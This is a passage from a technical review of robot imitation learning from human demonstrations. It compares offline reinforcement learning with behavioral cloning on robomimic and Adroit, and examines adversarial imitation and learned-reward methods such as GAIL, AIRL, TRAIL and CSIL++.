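The table compares plain cloning with the offline methods by success rate (%), using low-dimensional observations. It includes HBC because IRIS is essentially HBC with a learned value function for choosing the most promising of several sampled goals.

| Dataset | BC | BCQ | CQL | HBC | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift MG | 65.3 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 96.0 |
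| Can MG | 64.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
| Can PH | 95.3 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Square PH | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 |
| Transport PH | 17.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 41.3 |
| Tool Hang PH | 29.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Can MH | 86.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Square MH | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Transport MH | 11.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 10.7 |

BCQ beats cloning by 26 points on Lift MG and by nearly 11 on Can MG. On human data, it trails cloning by 7 points on Can PH, 23 on Can MH and 39 on Square MH. On the human Lift datasets, which the table omits, both methods succeed every time.

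BCQ drops in rank on human demonstrations but does not generally fail on them. It succeeds more often on Can PH (88.7 percent) than on Can MG (75.3 percent), but loses its lead over cloning because cloning improves by 31 points between the two datasets and BCQ by only 13. On Can MH, however, BCQ's success rate falls below its Can MG score. Only Lift and Can allow this comparison, since the other tasks have no machine-generated data.

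CQL doesn't show the same reversal because it has no lead over cloning on the MG datasets. It roughly matches cloning on Lift MG and almost never succeeds on Can MG. Its success rate on Can is higher with human data, but still far below cloning's.

With camera images, BCQ's lead over cloning on machine-generated data is smaller, at 9 points on Lift and 5 on Can. BCQ still trails cloning on human data, by 11 points on Can PH, 8 on Can MH and 29 on Square MH. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on giving the policy exact object positions.

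Comparing IRIS with HBC is a more controlled test of what value estimates add, because the two methods share most of their design. On Lift MG, choosing goals by value raises success from 47.3 to 96.0 percent, but the comparison is less exact on machine-generated data because the two methods used different low-level networks. On the human versions of Square, Transport and Tool Hang, where those networks had the same settings, choosing goals by value lowers success by 3 to 19 percentage points.

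### Mixed skill makes BCQ worse

Adding the "worse" demonstrations to the "better" ones lowers BCQ's success by 14 points on Can and 17 on Square, more than the 7 and 12 points that cloning loses. If BCQ could pick out the good actions, the weak demonstrations should have done it little harm.

Mixed operator skill isn't the main reason BCQ trails cloning, though. BCQ is 21 points behind on Can even when the data come only from the "better" operators, and it also trails on the PH sets, which mostly come from one experienced person.

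Can-Paired, which pairs a success with a failure from each starting position, is a simpler test. Both demonstrations begin with a similar grasp, and only the correct choice after it is rewarded. A policy that copied both outcomes equally often would succeed at most half the time, while one that followed the reward should approach 100 percent success. Mandlekar and colleagues note that BC-RNN is nearly perfect with 100 successful demonstrations from Can PH, so there is enough good data to learn the task.

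On Can-Paired, BCQ succeeded in 44.7 percent of attempts and CQL in 6.0 percent, both below the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. Plain cloning reached 64.0 percent and BC-RNN 70.0, although neither uses the reward. They may have exceeded 50 percent because the reported score comes from the best checkpoint, and because a policy that starts toward the bin can continue in that direction. IRIS did best at 75.3 percent, but HBC reached 70.7 without any value estimates. With images, BCQ scored 50.0 percent and cloning 56.7.

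In most human demonstrations, good and bad actions differ mainly in how long they delay success, so the Q-network has to detect small differences in value. BCQ also fails on Can-Paired, which doesn't have this difficulty. Small differences in value may make the other datasets harder, but they can't fully explain why BCQ fails.

### Errors in the Q-network

To check whether BCQ's generator was simply a poor imitator, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced it with the network used for plain cloning, keeping that network's mixture of action distributions and learning rate. They report that the only remaining difference when the robot ran was that cloning sampled an action at random, while BCQ chose one by its estimated value. BCQ's success fell to 32.0 percent on Can PH and 4.0 percent on Square MH, where cloning scored 95.3 and 52.7 percent. They concluded that the Q-network was responsible.

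Unlike random sampling, choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimated actions. Suppose 100 candidate actions are equally good, and the Q-network's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest estimate will then be about $2.5\sigma$ too high on average. Choosing that action does no harm if all the actions are equally good. But the errors are likely to be largest for unusual actions, so the highest estimate will often be for an action the operator would rarely have taken.

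### Narrow coverage and too little data

BCQ's optional perturbation actor adjusts each candidate action to raise its estimated value. It usually helped on machine-generated data, but on human data it reduced success from 88.7 to 8.0 percent on Can PH and from 50.0 to 3.3 percent on Square PH. The adjustments were small, with a scale of 0.05 for actions that range from −1 to 1.

Narrow coverage would explain this difference. MG's checkpoints range from incompetent to fairly good, so the data include the outcomes of many different actions in similar situations. A practiced person tends to repeat similar movements, so the Q-network has to extrapolate the values of nearby actions. An actor trained to maximize those values will then favor actions that the Q-network overestimates.

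The amount of data is a closely related explanation for BCQ's lead on Can MG, which has nine times as many time steps as Can MH and 25 times as many as Can PH. Can MG also contains many successes alongside its many failures. A single checkpoint with a success rate of 70 to 80 percent contributes 210 to 240 successful episodes, more than the 180 demonstrations used for training in Can PH after a tenth is set aside for validation. BCQ's lead might disappear on a small sample of MG, but the study varied dataset size only for BC-RNN on human data.

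Park and colleagues offer some evidence that Q-networks can learn from less data. Before training a Q-network on rewards, they train most of its layers to predict the next state from the current state and action. Poor demonstrations are as useful as good ones for this pretraining, since both show how the robot and objects move. On simulated walking robots, the offline method TD3+BC generally did better with pretraining and 10 percent of the data than without pretraining and with all of the data.

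That result probably overstates how well the method would cope with few human demonstrations. Park and colleagues selected the 10 percent by sampling individual time steps uniformly, so the smaller set still included moments from most of the original episodes. A dataset with a tenth as many demonstrations would cover far fewer starting positions and strategies. On robomimic, pretraining improved performance in seven of eight combinations of method and task, but all eight used machine-generated data.

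### Sparse reward, memory and tuning

The all-or-nothing reward can't explain the reversal by itself, because MG uses the same reward, but it may do more harm on the longer human tasks. A Transport PH demonstration takes 469 steps on average, so at a discount of 0.99 per step, success is worth about 0.009 at the start. The algorithm must also carry that value back through hundreds of estimates, each with its own error.

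BCQ and plain cloning both act on the current observation alone, so lack of memory doesn't explain why BCQ does worse either. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest combining memory with value learning, pointing to IRIS's small lead over BC-RNN on Can-Paired. But IRIS, which already combines the two, does worse than HBC on the harder human datasets. IRIS's value function doesn't receive the history, though, so memory could still improve the value estimates.

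Settings carried over from machine-generated data probably don't explain the reversal either, because Mandlekar and colleagues tuned BCQ separately for MG, PH and MH. They chose its settings for human data on Square and Transport, and it still lost badly on both tasks.

CQL's scores are weaker evidence than BCQ's about offline reinforcement learning on human data. The researchers tuned CQL mainly on Lift MG after it did poorly on harder datasets, and it was very sensitive to its settings. On Lift PH, a learning rate ten times smaller reduced its success rate from 92.7 to 21.3 percent. With images, limited GPU memory forced the researchers to use batches of 8 examples, compared with 1,024 for low-dimensional observations.

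### When offline reinforcement learning should win

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue that offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning even on expert demonstrations if rewards are sparse and only a few moments require a particular action. They also show that it can learn more from sufficiently noisy data than cloning learns from expert data, especially on long tasks. Noise helps because it reveals the results of more actions.

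Robomimic's human datasets meet only some of these conditions. The reward is sparse and several tasks are long, but grasping a nut and fitting it over a rod require precise actions at many moments. The operators' mistakes also add less variety than random exploration does. The need for precision and the limited variety are consistent with BCQ's poor results on Square. Can-Paired is harder to reconcile with the theory, because one obvious choice after the grasp decides the outcome. However, the theory describes what rewards make possible, and a particular algorithm may still fail to learn accurate values from 200 demonstrations.

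### Offline methods on the Adroit hand

Adroit's human datasets don't show the same reversal. On the pen task, cloning scored 34.4 in the original D4RL results. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov et al., 2023) reports scores of about 82 for both IQL and TD3+BC. IQL learns values only from recorded actions, while TD3+BC maximizes estimated value with a penalty for departing from the recorded action.

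On the other three tasks, IQL and TD3+BC score about 3 or less, and cloning does no better. The 25 human demonstrations are too few for any of these methods, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Park and colleagues reported a much higher score of 60.8 for AWAC on the door task, but it was the best of many small tests and isn't enough to establish that newer methods have solved the task.

Zhang, Sun and Xiong (2026), in *GoldenStart*, report newer results on Adroit's "cloned" sets. Like BCQ, their method generates candidate actions by imitation and scores them with a Q-network. It then trains a second network to produce the random noise that led to the best candidate, so later actions start from a promising point. The table gives normalized scores after training on the recordings alone, then after further practice in the simulator. ReBRAC is Tarasov and colleagues' refinement of TD3+BC,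 and FQL is the method that GoldenStart extends.

| Method | Pen | Door | Hammer | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 84, then 102 | 1, then 20 | 1, then 57 | 0, then 0 |
| ReBRAC | 74, then 138 | 0, then 102 | 7, then 125 | 1, then 7 |
| FQL | 53, then 149 | 0, then 102 | 0, then 127 | 0, then 62 |
| GoldenStart | 71, then 146 | 1, then 105 | 10, then 132 | 0, then 63 |

Without practice, every method scores 10 or below on the door, hammer and ball tasks. With practice, GoldenStart scores above 100 on the door and hammer tasks and 63 on the ball task. Practice lets the Q-network train on the results of actions missing from the recordings, so the improvement fits the narrow-coverage explanation. But practice also adds much more data, so the improvement could come from the quantity of data instead of its coverage. Since only half the data in the cloned sets is human, these scores don't measure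 how well the methods would do on human recordings alone.

### Newer methods on robomimic

Several newer methods estimate the value of a whole chunk of actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) develops this idea as Q-chunking. If the robot commits to ten actions at once, a single update can carry information about a reward back ten steps, with fewer uncertain estimates. Q-chunking is meant for robots that continue to practice after learning from recordings, so its gains from practice don't show how well it uses human demonstrations alone.

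Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RoMAN-Flow*, applied chunked values to robomimic's MH datasets without further practice. They first train a policy by imitation. It is a normalizing flow, a network that converts random noise into actions through reversible steps, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how likely the policy is to produce a recorded chunk. They then estimate the value $Q$ of each recorded chunk and a baseline $V$ for the situation, and continue training with the loss

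$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

This is imitation with unequal weights, where $a$ is a chunk. On robomimic, $\beta$ is 10, so a chunk valued 0.1 above the baseline gets a weight of about 2.7, and one valued 0.1 below it gets about 0.37. If the value estimates are wrong, the policy may copy the wrong operator too often, but it still trains only on recorded actions. BCQ instead picks the generated action with the highest estimated value.

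Following IQL, Wang and colleagues also fit the baseline $V$ only to recorded chunks. An error counts three times as much when the chunk's value is above the baseline as when it is below. The baseline therefore approximates the value of a better-than-average recorded choice, without taking a maximum over untried actions. They also adjust the rewards so that training relies more on recorded outcomes and less on estimates of later values, especially for more successful demonstrations.

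The table gives success rates in percent with camera images as input, with standard deviations across four training runs in parentheses. SERNF is another 2026 method that uses a simpler normalizing flow and TD3+BC.

| Method | Lift MH | Can MH | Square MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERNF, imitation | 79 (0) | 96 (0) | 61 (4) |
| SERNF, offline reinforcement learning | 91 (4) | 96 (2) | 68 (5) |
| RoMAN-Flow, imitation | 100 (0) | 97 (2) | 80 (3) |
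| RoMAN-Flow, offline reinforcement learning | 100 (0) | 96 (3) | 85 (3) |

Neither method shows the large drop in performance seen with BCQ. On Can, the reward stage makes almost no difference, perhaps because imitation already succeeds nearly every time. On Square, success rises by 7 points for SERNF and 5 for RoMAN-Flow. Both gains are a little over twice the standard error implied by the variation between runs, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

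The reward may not be responsible for all of RoMAN-Flow's gain. Its imitation stage lasts 30,000 training steps, and the reward stage adds 50,000 more with a higher learning rate for the policy. Wang and colleagues don't report results for continuing imitation for the same time. Network size mattered at least as much on Square, where three smaller versions scored 77 to 78 percent and the largest scored 85. When they compressed the final policy into a faster one that generates a chunk in a single step, success fell back to 80 percent.

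Their results on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark with human demonstrations, follow a similar pattern. The reward stage raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 85.6 to 92.2 percent. On the three other groups of tasks, imitation already succeeded at least 94 percent of the time, and the reward stage changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

On current evidence, offline reinforcement learning no longer has to do worse than cloning on human demonstrations. But the methods that avoid BCQ's losses on robomimic start from a strong imitation policy and add only a few points on the hardest task tested. Their published results don't include Transport or Tool Hang, where BCQ almost never succeeded. They also don't show whether the reward still helps more on machine-generated data, because Wang and colleagues used only MH and Park and colleagues used only MG. Testing RoMAN-Flow's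 two stages on equally large samples of Can MG and Can MH would show whether the gap seen with BCQ in 2021 remains.

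## Rewards learned from human demonstrations

Unlike offline reinforcement learning, adversarial imitation infers its reward from the demonstrations and lets the policy practice in a simulator. Practice should help most when human demonstrations are few, because the policy can experience situations missing from them. However, the inferred reward may measure resemblance to the recordings, including details that aren't part of the task, such as when the person stopped, how fast they moved and where unrelated objects lay.

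### The adversarial training loop

Training repeats three stages. First, the current policy acts in the simulator, and the algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer. The discriminator then trains on equal numbers of steps from the demonstrations and the buffer, and outputs a probability $D$ that a step came from the demonstrator. Finally, a formula converts $D$ into a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of it. As the policy improves, its steps become harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. If the policy matched the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than output 0.5 for every step.

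Researchers have proposed several reward formulas. The original method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses $-\ln(1-D)$. A later one, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$.

| $D$ | AIRL reward | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The two formulas give nearly the same reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's, but very different rewards for steps that don't. At $D=0.001$, the AIRL reward is about −6.9, enough to cancel the gain from a step at $D=0.999$. The GAIL reward at $D=0.001$ is about 0.001, which barely changes the policy's total reward.

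Because the GAIL reward is always positive, a policy can also collect more of it by making the episode last longer. If a simulated walking robot's episode ends when it falls, the robot earns reward for staying upright whether or not it walks like the demonstrator. The usual fix adds an "absorbing state" that continues after the episode ends and has its own learned reward, which removes most of the built-in advantage of long or short episodes.

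### Equal numbers of human and expert recordings

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to test which of over 50 design choices affect performance. They used ten tasks, counting each combination of environment and demonstrator as a separate task. Five used simulated walking robots, with demonstrations from a trained agent. The other five used D4RL's Adroit hand data, with "expert" sets for the pen, door and hammer and "human" sets for the door and hammer. They left out the human pen set because it is a single, very long trajectory.

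Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations for each task, so the human and expert sets had the same number of trajectories, unlike the full D4RL sets. To make imitation harder, they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. An expert door recording of 200 steps was left with about 10, for a total of about 110 across all 11 recordings.

They first sampled settings broadly and discarded the clearly bad ones. In the main experiment, they trained about 25,000 agents per task, each with a random combination of 43 settings. To compare the options for one setting, they took the 95th percentile of performance among the agents that used each option. This percentile is roughly the performance someone could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings. They measured performance by averaging the environment's own reward over the whole of training, so agents that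 learn quickly score higher.

The published scores set 1 as the human demonstrator's return on the human tasks and the expert's return on the expert tasks, so equal scores can represent very different returns. On the door task, the human's return was 796 and the expert's was 2,882. On the hammer task, they were 3,071 and 12,794. The table shows the agents' scores at the end of training on a common scale, where 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the expert's.

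| Agents, ranked by final score | Door, human | Door, expert | Hammer, human | Hammer, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 7 | 72 | 12 | 108 |
| 95th percentile | 24 | 91 | 29 | 126 |
| 99th percentile | 66 | 104 | 78 | 137 |
| Best agent | 108 | 116 | 142 | 145 |

With most settings, agents trained on human demonstrations did far worse than agents trained on expert demonstrations. At the 95th percentile, they scored about a quarter as much. But the gap almost disappears for the best agents, so 11 human demonstrations, combined with practice, can be enough to reach the expert's return on both tasks. Such agents are hard to find, because someone would have to train about 69 random combinations of settings for an even chance of getting one in the top 1 percent, and would then need the true reward to recognize it. The best scores are probably partly due to luck, as each combination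 had one training run per task.

Behavioral cloning with D4RL's full human sets scored 0.5 on the door and 1.5 on the hammer, on nearly the same scale as the adversarial agents. Those agents' 95th-percentile scores of 24 and 29 suggest that practice with a learned reward can get more out of human demonstrations than cloning does. But the comparison favors the adversarial agents, because cloning had no practice and was tried with far fewer combinations of settings.

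### Choices that depended on the demonstrator

The best reward formula depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or humans. With absorbing states, the AIRL reward did best in every environment that used demonstrations from trained agents. The GAIL reward did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

With human demonstrations, agents did better when the discriminator received only the state, but on most tasks with machine-generated demonstrations, they did better when it also received the action.

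Orsini and colleagues also got better results on the human tasks with a weaker discriminator, which had a smaller network, a lower learning rate and more regularization (techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely). Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, was one of the best regularizers on most tasks, but PUGAIL did better on the two human tasks. PUGAIL assumes that some of the policy's steps are already as good as the demonstrator's, so it doesn't train the discriminator to reject all of them.

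Orsini and colleagues attribute the greater need for regularization to discriminators overfitting more easily to the idiosyncrasies of human demonstrations. But a discriminator could also tell human recordings from the policy's behavior without overfitting, if the recordings differ from anything the policy can produce, for instance in speed. Its output would still be useless as a reward, and regularization could help by weakening the discriminator.

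### Bounded and unbounded penalties

The proposed explanation for the change in the best reward formula starts from a perfect discriminator. Let $E(s)$ be how often the demonstrator visits a state and $\pi(s)$ how often the policy does. The best possible output is then

$$D(s)=\frac{E(s)}{E(s)+\pi(s)}$$

With this $D$, the AIRL reward equals $\ln\big(E(s)/\pi(s)\big)$. Its average over the states that the policy visits is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,E)$, the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so maximizing the reward minimizes that divergence. The divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the policy spends any time in states that the demonstrator never visits.

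GAIL's training corresponds to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares both distributions with their average $M=\tfrac12(\pi+E)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi,E)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,M)\;\le\;\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

The formula printed in the paper omits the two factors of one half, and without them the limit would be $2\ln 2$. Suppose a person stops recording once the door is open, but the policy must continue for all 200 steps. If the policy spends a quarter of its time in states missing from the recordings and otherwise matches the person exactly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.10.

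A real discriminator gives a large but finite penalty, which can still change which policy scores highest. Suppose one policy opens the door in 150 steps that the discriminator can't distinguish from a person's ($D=0.5$), then waits for 50 steps at $D=0.001$. Another never opens the door and moves around near the handle for 200 steps at $D=0.2$. The total AIRL reward is −345 for the first policy and −277 for the second, so the policy that fails scores higher. GAIL ranks them correctly, with total rewards of 104 for the first and 45 for the second.

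Orsini and colleagues only suspect this, because they didn't test the cause directly, but they can rule out episode length as a simpler explanation. Without absorbing states, the GAIL reward did much better than the others on tasks where episodes vary in length, apparently because it encouraged long episodes. Policies on the door and hammer tasks can't earn extra reward this way, because their episodes always last 200 steps.

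### Stopping times, speed and the person's goal

The human recordings also differed from the expert ones in how episodes ended. People decided when the task was finished and had no time limit, so some demonstrations lasted longer than 200 steps and others were shorter. The policy could not end an episode early or extend it. Orsini and colleagues note that matching the human distribution of states exactly may therefore be impossible.

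A difference in speed could also explain why ignoring the actions helped. If a person takes 300 steps to open the door, a policy that passes through the same positions in 200 steps has to move one and a half times as fast. A discriminator given only positions may accept this movement, while one that is also given actions can reject nearly every step.

It is unclear whether the policy usually had too little time or too much, because sources differ on the number of trajectories in the human door demonstrations. The D4RL paper's count gives an average of 269 steps per demonstration, so a typical one would have to be sped up by about a third. TensorFlow's higher count gives an average of 135 steps, so the policy would usually have time left over.

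The environment's reward also didn't quite measure what the people were trying to do. On the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly before that. A policy that holds the door open until step 200 can keep collecting reward after a person would have stopped. The best policy trained on human door demonstrations had nearly four times the human return, perhaps partly for these reasons, so it wasn't necessarily better at opening doors. On the hammer task, some human demonstrations had low returns, and Orsini and colleagues suspect these attempts failed.

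They still consider the environment's reward a reasonable measure of quality, but say it is hard to draw general conclusions from two environments. A researcher could help separate the explanations by cutting off the expert recordings as soon as the door opens and changing their playback speed. If the GAIL reward then did better than the AIRL reward, the mismatch in length and speed would be enough to explain the change in ranking, without any other human trait.

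### Discriminators that memorize the recordings

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, directly demonstrated overfitting to human recordings. They teleoperated simulated robot arms with a 3D mouse to record 100 demonstrations for each task. Their discriminators received observations, including camera images, but no actions, and the reward was computed with the GAIL formula. Success earned one point per step for up to 200 steps, but this score was used only to measure performance, not to train the adversarial methods.

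An improved version of GAIL learned to lift a red block well, with a best average score of about 165 in the first 12 hours of training. When Żołna and colleagues added irrelevant blue and green blocks, its score fell to about 30. Behavioral cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. If the blocks started anywhere else, it could identify the episode as the policy's, even when the robot lifted the red block well. To confirm this, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more human demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the original demonstrations but was below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified successful human behavior as the policy's. The policy learned much better when the researchers started practice episodes from the block positions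 in the demonstrations, because the discriminator could no longer use those positions to distinguish the policy's episodes from the human ones.

Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. These frames show the layout of the blocks but almost none of the behavior, so a discriminator that can classify them must be using irrelevant details. TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximize

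$$G(\text{ordinary frames})-\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames}\ge\tfrac12\big]\,G(\text{early frames})$$

where $G$ is the usual GAIL objective, which is higher when the discriminator classifies correctly. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator identifies early frames at least as well as chance, the second term trains it to forget the features that it used.

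With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180, but only about 10 without random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images. Spectral normalization helped GAIL only slightly. The discriminator has to detect the red block's position to give a useful reward, and a general limit on its sensitivity can't make it ignore just the other two blocks.

The improved GAIL also stopped episodes early once the policy began to succeed. Otherwise, the discriminator would have to rely more on irrelevant differences as the policy began to behave like the demonstrator. TRAIL used the same early stopping, so its advantage came from the added term.

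TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on four tasks without deliberate distractions, including stacking blocks and inserting one into another object. Cloning from the same demonstrations only partly solved one task, lifting. The learned reward may not account for all of this large gap, because TRAIL could also practice the tasks and the cloning baseline was probably weak by later standards. On robomimic's Lift task, plain cloning from 200 human demonstrations succeeded every time, although the cameras and other conditions differed.

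Żołna and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on the true all-or-nothing reward, with the human demonstrations in its replay buffer. It solved only the lifting task, so practice alone doesn't explain TRAIL's success. TRAIL's learned reward gave feedback before the task was complete, which probably made it easier to find a solution.

Żołna and colleagues had no scripted or policy-generated demonstrations, so these results don't show that human recordings are easier to memorize than machine-made ones. Scripted demonstrations would also have started from 100 different layouts. Memorization may be a bigger problem with human data in practice because human demonstrations are expensive to collect, which limits the number of demonstrations and therefore layouts.

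### Human demonstrations that help early and hinder later

A learned reward can also hold back a policy that has become better than the human demonstrator. *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis, 2025) found this in a task where a simulated robot hand turns a block to a target orientation. For the 200 demonstrations, a person controlled the hand through a motion-tracking device, which gave limited feedback and made smooth control difficult. The block was in the target orientation for an average of only 24 percent of each episode, compared with 85 percent for a well-trained reinforcement learning agent. Most of the demonstrations also covered short, easy rotations.

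Kuang and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of the environment's reward and the discriminator's output:

$$r=(1-\delta)\,r_{\text{env}}+\delta D$$

The weight $\delta$ starts at 0.5 and declines during training, so the reward is never purely learned. With this reward, Goal-GAIL, an existing method, learned faster than reinforcement learning without demonstrations in the middle of training, but then slowed and finished with a lower success rate.

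The proposed explanation is that the demonstrations help with easy rotations but provide little information about hard ones, which are all that remain once the policy has mastered the easy ones. However, the decline may have causes other than the discriminator's reward, since another method that replayed the same demonstrations without a discriminator finished even lower. Both methods initially drew half of their training experience from the demonstrations, so repeating easy examples too often could partly explain the decline.

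Their own method, Goal-SAGAIL, gradually replaces the human demonstrations with the policy's own successes. For each new success, the algorithm finds the demonstration with the most similar starting and target orientations. If the new attempt earned more reward, or if no demonstration is similar enough, the algorithm adds the attempt to the set that the discriminator treats as expert behavior. The set has a maximum size, so older recordings eventually drop out. Goal-SAGAIL learned faster than Goal-GAIL throughout training and, by the end, matched reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

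The human recordings therefore saved practice time but didn't raise the final success rate. Kuang and colleagues also tested demonstrations from partly trained agents, but they used different simulators and different numbers of demonstrations, so we can't tell from their results which effects come from the demonstrator being human and which from the demonstrator being poor at the task.

### Rewards derived from a cloned policy

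Human demonstrations can be used both to clone an initial policy and to learn a reward for improving it. In adversarial imitation, starting from the cloned policy helps surprisingly little. Orsini and colleagues found that the cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the first updates came from a randomly initialized discriminator and Q-network. By the time these networks had become useful, the policy had lost much of its initial advantage.

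Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid this problem by calculating the reward from the cloned policy itself. Their method, CSIL, doesn't need a discriminator:

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\big(\log q(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid s)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the cloned policy, $p$ spreads probability evenly over all possible actions, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and the cloned policy predicts 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, an action of 0.3 gets a reward of about 2.1, and an action of 0.6 gets about −2.4. In an unfamiliar state, the cloned policy should also spread its probability evenly, so every action gets 0. This encourages the robot to return to familiar states, where it can get a positive reward. Ordinary networks can make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar states, so CSIL uses a final layer that makes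 the policy spread its probability evenly there.

The cloned policy is already optimal for CSIL's reward under the method's mathematical assumptions. Further training therefore starts with a reward that agrees with the policy, and it can improve the policy where the demonstrations give too little guidance. On the Adroit hand, CSIL matched or exceeded cloning, while several adversarial methods struggled. However, those demonstrations came from trained agents rather than people.

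Watson and colleagues also tested CSIL on robomimic's human demonstrations for Lift, Can and Square. They found that CSIL's usually positive reward was a poor fit for tasks that end on success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earned 0.5 per step by hovering near the goal could collect a discounted total of 50, but finishing the task would end its rewards. They solved this by subtracting the largest possible reward from each step's reward, which makes all rewards negative and encourages the robot to finish sooner. The GAIL formula that worked best on Adroit's human data is also always positive, so it could cause the same problem on robomimic unless the algorithm handles the end of an episode correctly.

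### Learned rewards and large pretrained models

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) report in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* that the original CSIL did poorly on harder robomimic tasks when learning from images. Their improved version, CSIL++, uses larger image encoders and a more stable Q-network. It matched CSIL on Can but did much better on Square.

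CSIL++ was also used to improve pi-0.5, a large robot model from Physical Intelligence, after the model had been trained on demonstrations with behavioral cloning. The large model stays fixed while a smaller policy learns through practice, and the robot carries out the average of their actions. For the Square task, the demonstrations were the 200 recordings in robomimic's expert set. For five other tasks, a program called MimicGen had expanded 10 source demonstrations into 200, so only Square tests directly recorded human data.

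Scherer and colleagues measured how far success fell short of 100 percent over 500,000 practice steps. The table converts their results to average success rates over those steps, so a method that learns slowly scores lower even if its final success rate is high. The cloned model doesn't practice. XQC+OD uses the same small policy, initial cloning and demonstrations as CSIL++, but receives the environment's sparse reward. ResFit is an earlier method that also uses a sparse reward.

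| Task | Cloned pi-0.5 | XQC+OD | ResFit | CSIL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84 | 64 | 87 | 94 |
| Coffee | 78 | 38 | 97 | 95 |
| Mug Cleanup | 68 | 18 | 85 | 79 |
| Threading | 14 | 3 | 2 | 79 |
| Nut Assembly | 22 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98 | 29 | 99 | 99 |

CSIL++ did better than cloning on every task, including Square, where its average was 10 points higher. On Threading, it raised success from 14 to 92 percent by the end of practice. It was the only method that never fell below the cloned model at the start of practice. Its advantage over XQC+OD is good evidence that the learned reward helps, but CSIL++ also keeps its policy close to the cloned one, which may account for part of the difference. ResFit's higher scores on Coffee and Mug Cleanup show that a sparse reward can sometimes work better.

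CSIL++ also uses some information from the true reward. It receives the environment's success signal when a task is finished, and because every earlier step has a negative reward, that signal adds a strong incentive to succeed. Cloning doesn't use this signal, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of practice, the success signal and the learned reward.

Training on more demonstrations sometimes worked better than practice. Scherer and colleagues used MimicGen to generate 2,000 demonstrations for each of five tasks and trained pi-0.5 on them. Pi-0.5's success rate rose to 54 percent on Nut Assembly, above the 28 percent average for CSIL++, but fell to 2 percent on Threading.

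On a physical robot, practice helped more than the same number of additional steps of human demonstrations. The task was to push a cube along a track with a rounded tool, which the cube could easily slide off. Starting from a model trained on 10,000 time steps of teleoperation, CSIL++ succeeded almost every time after 50,000 steps of practice, or about 28 minutes. When Scherer and colleagues instead trained the model on 50,000 more steps of human demonstrations, it succeeded about half the time. They tested each policy on 25 episodes, which is enough to establish a gap this large. However, the task requires constant correction, so it particularly suits a method that can practice.

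A reward derived from cloning can also reinforce a person's bad habits, such as hesitation, an example Scherer and colleagues give. If the cloned policy is ten times as likely to wait as to move in some state, waiting earns $\alpha\ln 10$, or about $2.3\alpha$, more than moving at that step. Making every reward negative discourages long pauses, because each extra step lowers the total reward, but it doesn't remove the preference for waiting. Robomimic's MH sets, where the slower operators supplied a third of the demonstrations, would be a harder test of the method than the expert recordings used for Square.

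## Choosing settings and checkpoints with or without the true reward

Behavioral cloning and adversarial imitation can train a policy without the true reward, but researchers often use that reward to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and network size, and to decide which saved checkpoint to report. In a simulator, the easiest way to make both choices is to run every candidate and keep the one with the highest true reward.

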